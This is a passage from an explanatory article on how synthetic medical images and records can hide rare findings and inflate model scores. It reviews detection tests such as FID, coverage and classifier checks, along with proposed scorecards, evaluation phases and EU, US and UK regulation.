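Even so, the review provides some evidence that synthetic data can help. Scores usually rose when developers added synthetic images to real ones and usually fell when they replaced all the real images. This agrees with the better-controlled experiments on chest X-rays, in which the benefit also extended to other hospitals.

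### How selective publication could raise the medians

Publication bias arises when studies with good results are more likely to be published than studies with poor ones. In an invented example, 200 teams add synthetic images that have no real effect. Their results vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 4%, so about half see a gain and half see a loss. If all the gains but only one in five of the losses are published, the median published result is a gain of about 2%. With a standard deviation of 8%, which is plausible for small test sets, the median would be about 4%, similar to the review's figure for AUROC.

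This shows that publication bias could produce medians of that size, not that the benefits in the review are an illusion. The usual statistical tests for publication bias need each result's uncertainty, but more than 80% of the studies did not fully report their sample sizes and the variation in their results. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues also excluded preprints and conference papers, where some of the disappointing results may have appeared. However, the losses from training only on synthetic images did get published, perhaps because teams find such losses easier to report when their main claim is about adding synthetic images.

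Research on SMOTE offers more direct evidence of selective reporting. Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 studies proposing a new method for unbalanced data reported their own method as the best overall. The exception was the only study that had registered its plan in advance. They also examined the evaluation methods of 71 studies and found that 35 had chosen settings by looking at test scores, which favours whichever method gets the most tuning.

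Intharah and colleagues found that, in the original papers, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons with a winner. This advantage largely disappeared when they reran nine simple variants with two strong prediction models. No variant's median AUROC differed from SMOTE's by more than 0.002.

Some independent tests have found that oversampling helps. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács of 85 methods on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include the strongest types of prediction model, for which later studies found little or no gain.

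Even a review free of publication bias cannot show a benefit to patients if its studies did not measure one. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed 160 studies but do not report how many measured doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. They required only that a study include a numerical measure of a downstream model's performance. Intharah and colleagues looked for studies that compared decisions made with and without SMOTE-trained models and found none.

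## Statistical tests for detecting the distortion

Most statistical tests of synthetic data average over all patients, so a generator can omit a rare finding and still score well. Developers are more likely to notice the omission if they check for that finding specifically, or if they compare a downstream model's results on real and synthetic cases.

### An invented dataset with a missing finding

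Suppose a hospital has chest X-rays and records from 1,000 real patients, and a generator trained on them has produced 1,000 synthetic patients.

| Feature | Real patients | Synthetic patients | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48% | 49% | 1 |
| Over 65 | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Cough | 52% | 51% | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Small lung nodule | 4% | 0% | 4 |

The generator fails to reproduce any small lung nodules, which can be early cancers. The synthetic data still appear to have high fidelity because the average difference is only 1.2 percentage points.

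### Comparing variables and correlations

The simplest test compares one variable at a time. For a measurement such as age, researchers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

*D* = max |*F*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>S</sub>(*x*)|,

where *F*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) is the share of real patients with a value of *x* or less and *F*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) is the same share of synthetic patients. If a generator drops a group that makes up a share *t* of patients and changes nothing else, the true value of *D* cannot exceed *t*. Here the limit is 0.04. With 1,000 patients in each set, however, *D* is statistically significant only above about 0.06. A comparison of ages would therefore probably miss the loss even if every patient with a nodule were over 80.

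Counting nodules would reveal the distortion. If the synthetic patients had nodules at the real rate, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 patients would be less than one in a quadrillion. But this check works only if someone has recorded nodules as a variable and reads that row of the table instead of the average.

Comparing correlations extends the check to pairs of variables. It could expose a generator that produces the right numbers of smokers and nodules but assigns nodules to smokers and non-smokers equally often. It can still miss a rare combination of three features, such as nodules in women who have never smoked.

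People sometimes notice differences that these comparisons miss. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two breast radiology fellows assessed 130 real and 130 synthetic images. Lesion shape and internal enhancement (how the lesions brighten after an injection of contrast dye) did not differ significantly between the two sets, but the fellows could still tell real images from synthetic ones better than chance.

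Large samples can make a tiny difference statistically significant. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) describes a generator that produces two views of the same breast. A non-expert judged the two views consistent in 94% of 500 synthetic cases. The researchers also measured how much the breast's outlines in the two views overlapped. The difference between synthetic cases and 2,500 real ones was statistically significant, but the averages differed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

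### A classifier that looks for synthetic records

A classifier can compare all the variables at once. Researchers mix real and synthetic records, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on records they held back. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference.

This test is good at finding odd combinations of features and faults that run through the whole dataset. It is poor at finding rare omissions. If the synthetic data differ from the real data only in lacking a group with share *t*, the best possible classifier recognises that group as real and cannot separate anybody else. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, its accuracy is

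(1 + *t*)/2,

or 52% in the example. Most developers would be delighted with that result. High accuracy is hard to interpret too: a classifier that reaches 100% by spotting a watermark provides no information about nodules.

A detector may also flag genuine images as synthetic because they show signs of illness. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes checks that a developer could run on chest X-rays before accepting them into a dataset. One program for detecting synthetic X-rays wrongly flagged 9.8% of genuine X-rays with an abnormal finding, but only 2.4% of those without one. An automatic quality check had a larger bias, passing 83% of genuine X-rays without an abnormal finding and 55% of those with one.

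A developer who used this quality check as a filter could therefore cause masking. Of the study's 2,297 genuine X-rays, 703 (31%) showed a finding, compared with 23% of the 1,717 that passed the check.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

For images, the usual measure of fidelity is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, known as features. The calculation then compares the averages of those features, and how they vary together, in the real and synthetic sets:

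FID = |μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>|² + Tr(Σ<sub>R</sub> + Σ<sub>S</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>R</sub>Σ<sub>S</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>).

Here μ is the list of average features, Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID means a closer match. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

(μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>)² + (σ<sub>R</sub> − σ<sub>S</sub>)²,

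where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose one feature averages 2 in X-rays with a nodule and 0 in all others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If 4% of patients have nodules and the generator leaves them all out, the FID is only 0.012. If the generator instead keeps the nodules but makes every image slightly too bright, shifting the feature by 0.2, the FID is 0.04. A developer trying to lower the FID would therefore gain more from correcting the brightness than from restoring the nodules.

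### Precision, coverage and copying

A poor FID can mean that some synthetic images are implausible or that some kinds of real image are missing from the synthetic set. Other measures distinguish between these two faults. They treat images as close if their features are similar.

- **Precision** is the share of synthetic images that lie close to a real one.
- **Recall** is the share of real images that lie close to a synthetic one. It draws a neighbourhood around each synthetic image and counts the real images inside.
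- **Coverage** is the share of real images that have a synthetic one nearby. It draws the neighbourhoods around the real images instead, so that one odd synthetic image with a very large neighbourhood cannot inflate the result.

In the example, precision could be 100%, since every synthetic X-ray resembles a real one. Coverage would be about 96% if the features separate nodules clearly from everything else, and higher if they do not. In the 96% case, overall coverage is high even though coverage of the nodule X-rays is zero, which a developer would see only by calculating it for those X-rays alone.

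Ahmed Alaa and colleagues proposed a refinement in 2022 that can reveal that unusual patients are missing, even when nobody knows which kind. It marks out the region that holds, say, the most typical 90% of real patients. A faithful generator should put about 90% of its synthetic patients there. If the nodule patients all belong to the least typical tenth, the generator in the example would put 94% there (0.90/0.96), which suggests that its patients are too ordinary, so the highest figure is not necessarily the best.

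Alaa and colleagues also proposed a measure of authenticity, the share of synthetic records that are not near-copies of a training record. Copying needs a separate check because a copied X-ray is realistic, so it improves precision even though it exposes a patient's data. If that patient is also in the test set, the copy leaks the test answer into the training data.

### Faults planted in real scans

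Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, tested which faults such measures detect. They damaged real lung CT scans and chest X-rays in known ways, each at four levels of severity. They changed the brightness, blurred images, deformed organs, reduced the variety among patients, repeated cases and added copies.

For each fault, they compared both the damaged set and its undamaged original with a separate set of real images. They counted the fault as detected only if the measure worsened reliably and by more than it normally varied between undamaged sets.

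Across 233 settings, no measure detected every fault. A partial loss of variety, the planted fault closest to masking, was hard to detect in both CT scans and X-rays. Repeated cases were easier to detect, and the measure WAD-DIV, which compares how far apart neighbouring images lie in the real and synthetic sets, detected them at the lowest severity. Recall and coverage generally responded only at higher severities. No general measure reliably detected copies, but a program designed to find them detected exact ones.

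Seyfarth and colleagues better predicted how much variety they had removed from the CT scans when they combined measures. With FID alone, the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time (*R*² = −0.10). Adding a version of WAD-DIV raised *R*², the share of the variation explained, to 0.73. They chose this example after seeing the results, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

Some measures even give better scores to synthetic data that leave out rare cases. Seyfarth and colleagues cite tests by Deo and others on brain scans, in which some scores improved when the researchers removed rare anatomical groups. A developer who used such a score to choose a generator could pick the one that leaves out the largest number of unusual patients.

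### Can a pretrained network certify realism?

FID, precision and coverage all depend on the network that supplies the features. Jin and colleagues object that such a network is not enough to establish that an image is medically realistic. They take realism to mean agreement with patients' images and medical knowledge, which a pretrained network only approximates. A good FID shows that synthetic and real images agree in the network's features. Treating that agreement as medical realism is another case of surreptitious substitution, the mistake of forgetting that a model has replaced the real thing.

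They would still accept such a score if its developers had first tested the network thoroughly on the relevant medical images and knowledge, stated the limits of the method, and added another evaluation that directly compares the images with patients' images or medical knowledge.

The objection is partly too strong, because FID does compare synthetic images with real patients' images. The network only determines which differences affect the score. But that is a serious limitation if the network doesn't detect nodules, which may well be true of one trained on photographs of dogs and cars.

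Seyfarth and colleagues found that a network trained on medical images was not always better at detecting faults than one trained on everyday photographs. On chest X-rays, the medical network RadImageNet detected changes in brightness earlier, but the network trained on photographs was more sensitive to lost variety and deformed anatomy. Changing the network altered whether a measure detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be before it did, in 38% of comparisons on CT scans and 61% on X-rays.

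The choice of network also changed which of 24 X-ray generators ranked first by FID, and the two networks' rankings had a correlation of only 0.45. These results support Jin and colleagues' demand for a second kind of evidence.

### Testing directly for inflated scores

The most direct test for apparent progress is to run the same downstream model on real and synthetic cases. Suppose two models diagnose the patients in the invented dataset, with these accuracies:

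| Test patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 960 real patients without nodules | 90% | 89% |
| 40 real patients with nodules | 25% | 75% |
| All 1,000 real patients | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic patients | 90% | 89% |

**Comparing overall scores.** Model A scores 2.6 points higher on the synthetic patients than on the real ones. The cause could be an easier mix of patients or easier cases of each kind. Let *r*<sub>k</sub> and *s*<sub>k</sub> be the shares of patients with condition *k* in the real and synthetic sets, and let *a*<sub>k</sub> and *b*<sub>k</sub> be the model's accuracy on them. The difference between the synthetic and real scores is then

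Σ *s*<sub>k</sub>(*b*<sub>k</sub> − *a*<sub>k</sub>) + Σ (*s*<sub>k</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>)*a*<sub>k</sub>.

The first sum measures the effect of easier cases, and the second measures the effect of an easier mix. For Model A, the first is zero and the second is 0.04 × 90 − 0.04 × 25 = 2.6 points. Calculating them separately can reveal two errors that cancel out in the overall score.

This test needs many patients. With 1,000 in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.6 points falls just short of statistical significance.

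**Comparing rankings.** Model A scores higher on synthetic patients, and Model B scores higher on real ones. This reversal matters more to a developer choosing between them than the size of the gap between synthetic and real scores, since a test that inflated every model's score equally would still identify the best one. But two models are too few to validate a test, because a useless test would rank them correctly half the time by chance. It would rank five correctly only once in 120 attempts. The comparison is also unreliable when models have nearly equal scores, as these two do.

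**Comparing results separately for each finding** exposes the problem most clearly. The synthetic set contains no nodules, so it hides a difference between the models that appears in the real data. Only 40 real patients have nodules, but the uncertainty ranges are about 13% to 41% for Model A and 59% to 87% for Model B, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The method works only for findings that somebody thought to list. If nobody had labelled the nodules, these 40 patients could not have been picked out of the 1,000.

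**Testing on a second generator's data.** Suppose another generator, trained at a different hospital, produces data in which 3% of patients have nodules. If those cases are as hard as real ones, Model A scores 88.1% and Model B scores 88.6%, reversing their ranking. This test can expose a fault without any new real patients, and can also show whether a model benefits from patterns specific to one generator, as the language models did in Xu and colleagues' translation study.

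A disagreement between two generators does not show which one is right. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right if both were trained on the same X-rays, because both may fail to reproduce the same finding.

### Whether quality scores predict performance

Developers often use quality scores to choose a generator, but a study of radiomics casts doubt on the assumption that better scores lead to better downstream models. Radiomics turns scans into tables of measurements, such as a tumour's shape and texture. According to OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*, the study, published by García-Hidalgo and colleagues in *European Radiology* in June 2026, tested three generators on 50 public datasets and compared five quality measures with the change in downstream models' performance under external validation.

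Higher quality scores correlated moderately with better performance across the pooled results, but the correlation disappeared within each generator. Choosing generators by their quality scores produced worse models than training on real data alone.

The researchers describe this as an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individual cases from differences between groups. In an invented example, generator X has quality scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and lowers AUROC by about 0.04 on every dataset. Generator Y scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and lowers AUROC by about 0.01. Pooling the results produces a strong correlation between quality and performance, but Y's score on a particular dataset does not predict how well it will work there. A developer could use the scores to pick Y as the less harmful generator, but would still do worse than with no synthetic data.

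According to its title, the study's external validation was "simulated", so that validation is weaker evidence than a test at separate hospitals would be. The study covers tables of measurements, and quality scores might predict performance better for whole images.

Seyfarth and colleagues tested whether generators with a better FID produced more realistic disease, though they did not train diagnostic models. They used a separate AI model to score real and synthetic CT scans for 18 kinds of abnormality, then measured how closely the two sets of scores matched. Across 27 generators, a better FID was not generally associated with a closer match (the median correlation was −0.19). On 12 of the 18 abnormalities, the generator with the best FID matched the real scans less closely than a generator ranked 22nd by FID.

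The copy detector flagged 625 suspected copies from the CT generator with the best FID and 374 from the one ranked 22nd. Part of a good FID may therefore come from copying patients' images in the training data. The researchers trained each generator only once for these comparisons, so the exact rankings might change if they repeated the training.

Studies of synthetic data lack common evaluation measures, which makes it hard to build up evidence about which measures work. *Standardizing Trust*, an article from the European synthetic health data project SYNTHIA, reports a review of 188 publications across six areas of the life sciences. The reviewers found 156 evaluation measures, 142 of which appeared in only one area.

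### Checking images for clinical trials

Scanner makers want to replace some patients in their trials with synthetic images. Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues published a test for such images in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the test combines statistics with computational topology, which describes a shape by features such as its separate pieces and holes. The team used the test to compare synthetic mammograms with images from real patients at different radiation doses.

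This kind of test could detect structural changes that don't affect an image's average brightness or texture, such as a mass that has broken into fragments. It may be less useful for a disease that changes how bright a tissue looks but not its shape. Like other comparisons of whole sets of images, it could also fail when a structure is missing from only a few patients.

Gel aims for a trial that uses synthetic images to lead to the same conclusion about a device as a trial in patients. This is a better goal than visual realism because the images are used to judge the device. The published account does not report how often the tool wrongly accepts a flawed set of images, which a regulator would need to know. The team is discussing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how to adapt the tool for evaluating devices before and after they reach the market.

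Another new test treats each brain scan as a continuous function instead of a collection of separate points. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes how researchers trained a diffusion model on scans of people tapping their fingers, then used the test to compare the model's output with real scans. They found systematic differences.

### Synthetic cases that expose weaknesses

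Synthetic test data can also make a model look worse, which can be useful. A hospital may have too few real patients from a small group to measure a model's performance on them, but a generator can supply synthetic ones. Boris van Breugel and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for tabular data. In their experiments, synthetic test sets estimated performance on small groups more accurately than the few available real cases did.

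This can work because a small real sample is very imprecise. If a model's true accuracy in a group is *p*, the typical error of an estimate from *n* cases is

√(bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where the bias is how much easier or harder the test cases are than real patients. With 10 real patients and a true accuracy of 70%, the bias is zero but the typical error is 14 percentage points. With 1,000 synthetic patients who are 5 points too easy, the typical error is only 5 points. If they are 20 points too easy, it is 20 points, and the 10 real patients would have been the better test. The difficulty is that nobody can measure the bias precisely without more real patients from the group.

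Physical simulation can produce rare cases without learning them from patients. At the FDA, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) created T-SYNTH, a public collection of synthetic breast images. Their program builds a digital breast and simulates the X-ray imaging, so the exact position and outline of every mass are known. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the team used T-SYNTH to test how well AI models find lesions as breast density, mass size and mass density vary. Such a test could show that a model misses small masses in dense breasts even if its average score is high. The FDA warns that the collection cannot fully replace real patient data. Like Synthea, it contains only the kinds of variation that its developers programmed.

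Trained generators can produce more varied groups on request. In the Radiological Society of North America article *Addressing Bias in Imaging AI to Improve Patient Equity*, Dr. Gichoya describes asking a generator for chest X-rays of only Black patients, patients with an enlarged heart, or patients with a support device. Developers could then examine a group in which a model performs badly, without collecting a new dataset each time. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* applies the same idea to CT scans, systematically varying patients' characteristics and reporting a model's performance for each group.

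A model's failure on synthetic cases is a reason to test it on similar real patients. If a model missed most of 200 synthetic X-rays with nodules, the hospital could search its archive for real nodules and test the model on those. The model might do just as badly, or it might do better because the generator had drawn nodules that no radiologist would recognise. A good result on synthetic cases is less trustworthy than a bad one, because the generator may have drawn only large, obvious nodules.

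## Practices and rules for preventing the distortion

The statistical tests above examine synthetic data that already exist. Researchers have also proposed steps to take earlier, when a developer is deciding whether to generate synthetic data, and later, when a model reaches patients. Most are voluntary, and few have any evidence supporting them yet.

### Deciding whether to generate data at all

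Jin and colleagues want developers to start by naming the clinical problem, who would benefit from solving it and who might be harmed. Developers should then compare synthetic images with the alternatives, including doing nothing. A hospital with too few scans could improve how it collects them and asks for consent. It could also join other hospitals in federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model. Both alternatives add data from real patients, so neither introduces the gaps left by an image generator. But a hospital will see few cases of a rare disease however well it keeps its records, and federated learning works only if the hospitals label their cases in the same way.

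The next question is what the synthetic data are for. One common purpose is to share them in place of confidential records. Kulynych and colleagues write *S* for the real dataset and *S*′ for the synthetic one. An outside researcher who runs an analysis *f* on the synthetic data should get nearly the same answer as on the real data:

*f*(*S*) ≈ *f*(*S*′) for every *f* in the intended set of analyses.

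Synthetic data must give accurate results while hiding whether any particular person was in the real dataset. Nobody can guarantee both for a large enough set of analyses, because an attacker who collects enough accurate answers about a dataset can reconstruct its records. Synthetic data are therefore suitable for sharing only if the owner knows in advance which few analyses people will run. The US Census Bureau took this approach in 2020, when it chose which statistics to preserve and set a mathematical limit on what the output could reveal about anyone.

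A hospital that releases synthetic records for general use cannot guarantee that they preserve the information each use needs. If it designed the records for studies of bed occupancy, a developer who uses them to train a nodule detector cannot know whether they preserve the signs of nodules in the real data. For broad purposes, Kulynych and colleagues recommend giving researchers restricted access to the real data, for example on a secure computer system.

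People also add synthetic patients to make an estimate more precise. Suppose a model diagnoses 35 of 50 real patients correctly, which is 70% with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If the developer adds 950 synthetic patients and the model is right on 70% of those too, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, even though the number of real patients hasn't changed. This margin of error is too narrow because the formula doesn't account for any difference between synthetic and real patients. A synthetic test set may still give a better estimate than a handful of real cases.

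Some statistical methods correct for this distortion. Prediction-powered inference, for example, uses a small set of real measurements to estimate and remove the error in a larger set of predicted ones. According to Kulynych and colleagues, such methods cover only certain kinds of estimate, and most apply to real patients with some values filled in, not to wholly synthetic patients.

### Stating what the generator will lose

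Jin and colleagues ask developers to report the assumptions behind a generator, the medical knowledge they built into it, and the groups of patients it may misrepresent. If the documentation specifically states that a dataset contains no patients with the most advanced stage of kidney disease, users know that a model's good score on that dataset does not apply to those patients.

But developers can list only the losses they know about. For the rest, Jin and colleagues supply a standard declaration that synthetic images do not automatically correspond to real illness and that every generator introduces some biases nobody can completely remove. The warning is fair, but because it is the same for every generator, it cannot help anyone judge which generator is better.

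Their advice to journal reviewers may help more. They say reviewers should not reject a paper because its authors found weaknesses in their own method, but should consider rejecting one whose authors never looked for any. Teams may now fear that reporting failures will only make their papers harder to publish.

### Labels that stay with the image

Jin and colleagues recommend marking images as synthetic in file names, in the information stored with each file and on the screen when someone views them. For DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, they propose adding the value "SYNTHETIC" to the existing Content Qualification field. The file should also record which generator produced the image, from what input and training data, and how well the generator performed in evaluation. Anyone who trains a model on such images should declare what share of the data was synthetic.

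Some researchers object to the phrase "synthetic medical image" because doctors take "medical image" to mean a picture of a patient. They prefer "synthetic image" or "symage", a word they coined.

Labeling synthetic scans can prevent an inflated score. In a hypothetical example, a test collection contains 800 real scans and 200 synthetic ones that are no longer labeled as synthetic. A model is right on 85% of the real scans and 98% of the synthetic ones, so its developer reports 87.6%. With the labels intact, the developer could have removed the synthetic scans and reported 85%.

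However, labels are easy to lose. Exporting a DICOM scan as an ordinary picture file can remove the field that holds the label. A visible watermark is harder to remove, but a model may learn to recognise it instead of the disease.

### A scorecard from FDA researchers

Researchers at the FDA have designed a standard report to accompany a synthetic dataset. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, explain why a fidelity score is not enough. They show synthetic mammograms that scored well on fidelity although one had several nipple-like structures. Their report covers seven criteria:

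- **Congruence:** how closely the synthetic data match real data.
- **Coverage:** how much of the variety among real patients they include.
- **Constraint:** whether they respect known limits, such as the number of nipples on a breast.
- **Completeness:** whether they contain the details the task requires.
- **Consistency:** whether their quality holds up across groups of patients.
- **Compliance:** whether they meet privacy rules and format standards.
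- **Comprehension:** how clearly the documentation explains them.

The report also has spaces for intended uses, known biases, failure cases and a description of the real data that served as the reference.

Two years later, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues released ScoreCard, free software that covers every criterion except compliance (*Beyond Fidelity*, 2026). They tried it on three kinds of image and found shortcomings in each.

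In one comparison of mammograms, researchers plotted features of real American images and of two synthetic sets, then drew an outline around each set. The outline for images from a generator trained on Swedish women overlapped the American one by 76%, compared with 41% for images from a generator trained on Vietnamese women. The generators were also of different types, so the patients' nationality may not explain the gap. Synthetic head scans from a physics simulation covered only a narrow part of the brightness range of 1,800 real scans. Synthetic tissue images matched the real ones fairly well, but 44% of their accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real images.

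ScoreCard can detect a general lack of variety, but it could miss the loss of rare cases. If images of a rare disease fall in the middle of the plot, a generator can omit all of them without changing the outline. In the tissue example, the constraint measure counted how often a synthetic image had a feature outside the range found in 16 real reference images. An accurate image of tissue unlike any of those 16 would count as a violation, so a developer who deleted every violation would remove unusual cases.

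Kahaki and colleagues set no passing score, because the meaning of each number depends on the task. They are still studying whether the scores predict how well downstream models perform, so a good scorecard describes a dataset but is not yet a reason to trust a model trained on it.

### Five phases of evaluation

Jin and colleagues also propose limits on what developers may claim. They adapt the phases of drug trials to models trained on synthetic images.

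| Phase | What the developer does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests the model on held-out data | The method deserves further study |
| 1 | Tests it on external validation data | The model performs this well on those data when it works alone |
| 2 | Has clinicians use it on external validation data | Clinicians and the model together perform this well in an early study |
| 3 | Runs a large randomised trial in conditions close to normal practice | The model improves whatever the trial measured |
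| 4 | Monitors it after deployment | The model still works in routine care |

By this standard, most of the field is still in the first phase. Nearly all the studies in Castagno and colleagues' review stopped at internal validation, which corresponds to Phase 0. The RoentGen-v2 team reached Phase 1 by testing its classifiers on four external X-ray datasets.

The comparison with drugs is useful but imperfect. A held-out test set of real patients' scans is better evidence than the comparison suggests, because Phase 0 of drug development involves cells or animals. A test set made entirely of synthetic scans is much worse evidence. Both tests count as Phase 0, so developers need to say which they ran.

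Phase 3 also differs from a drug trial because it may use old cases. Having doctors diagnose last year's scans with and without the model can show that it improves their decisions, but not that it improves patients' health, because those patients have already had their treatment.

The phases set no minimum number of rare cases, so a model could pass each one on its average score. Jin and colleagues address this separately by asking for results by subgroup and a description of when the model fails.

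### Where the real test patients come from

Testing a model takes far fewer real patients than training it, so developers who turn to synthetic data because they lack real patients may still have enough for a proper test. This eases the problem that Kulynych and colleagues call a circular dependency, in which developers with enough real patients for a proper test might not need a generator.

A developer can learn more from a small test set by running both models on the same patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on real data alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and one trained with synthetic data added diagnoses 80 correctly. If each model was tested on a different group of 100, the difference could easily be chance. But if both were tested on the same 100, the second model might correct 12 of the first one's mistakes and make two new ones. If the models were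 equally good, those 14 patients would split at least that unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

The developer has to set the test patients aside before training the generator, because the generator may otherwise copy them into the training data. A hospital that cannot set aside 100 patients could use cross-validation, which uses each patient for testing once, but it would have to retrain the generator for every round. Hospitals could also combine their test results without sharing patient records if each ran the finished model on its own patients and reported only the results.

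Even with these practices, testing a model on the rarest forms of a disease remains difficult. If hospitals cannot find enough patients with such a form, the developer should report that the model's performance on them is unknown. Kulynych and colleagues consider at least a small representative test set essential before deployment.

### Two generators under review

Jin and colleagues tried out their recommendations on two published generators. One was their own group's DermSynth3D, which takes skin lesions from photographs, blends them onto three-dimensional models of the body and produces pictures from many angles. The other was MedSyn, which produces three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs from written descriptions. Both papers clearly describe their images as synthetic, but the accompanying software did not label the files that way. DermSynth3D, for example, saved its output by default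 in a folder called "blended_lesions".

DermSynth3D's most important fault for masking is its developers' unstated assumption that location, size and skin tone do not matter. The program can place a lesion anywhere on the body, but real skin diseases favour particular places, so its images lose a clue that doctors use. This could make diagnosis harder for a model rather than easier, but the images misrepresent the disease either way.

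The review also found claims that went beyond the evidence. The DermSynth3D team called its images photo-realistic without testing their realism, and claimed a significant improvement in detecting wounds without a statistical test. It said it had evaluated the method on various dermatology tasks, but it used only two, which were closely related. The team justified building the generator by citing a lack of large datasets, yet its own results levelled off after 400 synthetic images.

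MedSyn's developers did more to check realism, using both automated scores and assessments of the scans by ten radiologists. Jin and colleagues still found no evidence that MedSyn's language model could interpret CT reports well enough to guide the images. The MedSyn paper did not report ethics approval for using a hospital's private scans or for surveying the radiologists.

MedSyn's developers also deliberately didn't tell the radiologists that some scans were synthetic. Their reason was sensible, since people who know an image may be artificial may judge it more harshly. But Jin and colleagues point out that the radiologists could have formed false ideas about how lung disease looks. An ethics board could have weighed the two concerns, and the developers could have revealed which scans were synthetic after the survey.

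### Synthetic trust

In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn that a large synthetic dataset can make people too confident in a model. They define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence from assuming that synthetic data preserve the clinical validity and diversity of real populations. In their example, somebody generates 1,000 patient records from those of ten Native Americans. The dataset looks large enough to represent a varied population, but all its information about that population comes from ten people.

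They discuss tables of patient data, not images or text, and propose safeguards for each stage of a project.

- **Generation:** Developers document the method, the gaps in coverage and the ratio of synthetic to real patients. Clinicians deliberately look for implausible records.
- **Development:** Developers measure how much performance drops on real data and check that the synthetic data retain enough variety.
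- **Deployment:** Hospitals compare the model's accuracy on real patients with its earlier results on synthetic ones. The software flags any prediction that depends mostly on synthetic data.

Koul and colleagues also suggest numerical limits, such as a difference of at most 10% between the synthetic and real distributions and a drop in sensitivity of at most 5% in under-represented groups. The first limit is too loose to prevent masking. In the invented chest X-ray dataset described earlier, the generator left out every small lung nodule, but the synthetic data could still pass because only 4% of patients had one. The second limit would catch the problem if the developer had enough real patients with nodules. But with only ten patients from a group, one extra missed diagnosis lowers sensitivity by 10 percentage points, so nobody could tell whether the model met the limit.

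Some of the other safeguards could backfire or be hard to carry out. Koul and colleagues recommend removing extreme values that may be data-entry errors, but some extreme values are real measurements from very sick people. They also want software to state how much a diagnosis depends on synthetic training cases (70%, for instance), but they do not demonstrate a reliable way to calculate that figure.

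### Which proposals have evidence behind them

The best-supported practices are the simplest. The re-analysis of preterm-birth studies showed how much it matters to set the test patients aside before creating synthetic ones, and the model collapse experiments showed the value of keeping real records in the training data. Both address specific errors, but neither guarantees that a generator has preserved rare forms of a disease.

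ScoreCard was demonstrated on three kinds of image, but the demonstration did not test whether it leads to better models. Jin and colleagues applied their own recommendations to two papers, and other reviewers might have found different faults. They report no trial of the five phases or the DICOM label, and Koul and colleagues report no trial of their safeguards. A useful trial would give the recommendations to some development teams and not to others, then compare how much each team's published scores overstated performance on real patients.

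### Binding rules and official advice

The binding rules mostly concern medical devices and pat 
ients' data in general. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their purpose. A synthetic dataset without atypical patients could fail to meet that requirement. But under the Act's original timetable, these requirements would not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027.

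Another EU law may increase the supply of synthetic records. The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, aims to make health data available across borders for research and planning. Kulynych and colleagues say it pressures healthcare providers to share more data while obeying strict privacy rules, and that companies are marketing synthetic data as a way to do both. They consider synthetic data unsuitable for such a broad range of uses when the results need to be valid.

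Much of what US and UK regulators have published on synthetic data is advice or research. The FDA defines the term in a glossary it describes as an educational resource. Kahaki and colleagues work for the FDA but state that their findings do not necessarily represent its official position. No rule requires developers to use ScoreCard.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, published a report in July 2025 on using synthetic data to develop AI medical devices. It discusses what manufacturers should consider when including such data in an application to regulators. The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* describes the report as a first step that complements existing guidance, and calls its ideas preliminary.

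Regulators hope to use synthetic data themselves. According to Duke University's *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (2025), the MHRA's research data service wants to validate synthetic patients for enlarging studies and for use as comparison groups in trials. The synthetic breast cancer patients who died at little more than a third of the real rate show why that validation has to include outcomes as well as characteristics at diagnosis. The Duke report also advises describing synthetic data by their context and purpose, because a general definition can mislead. For example, a dataset good enough for testing software may be useless for testing a diagnosis.

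### Research without ethics review

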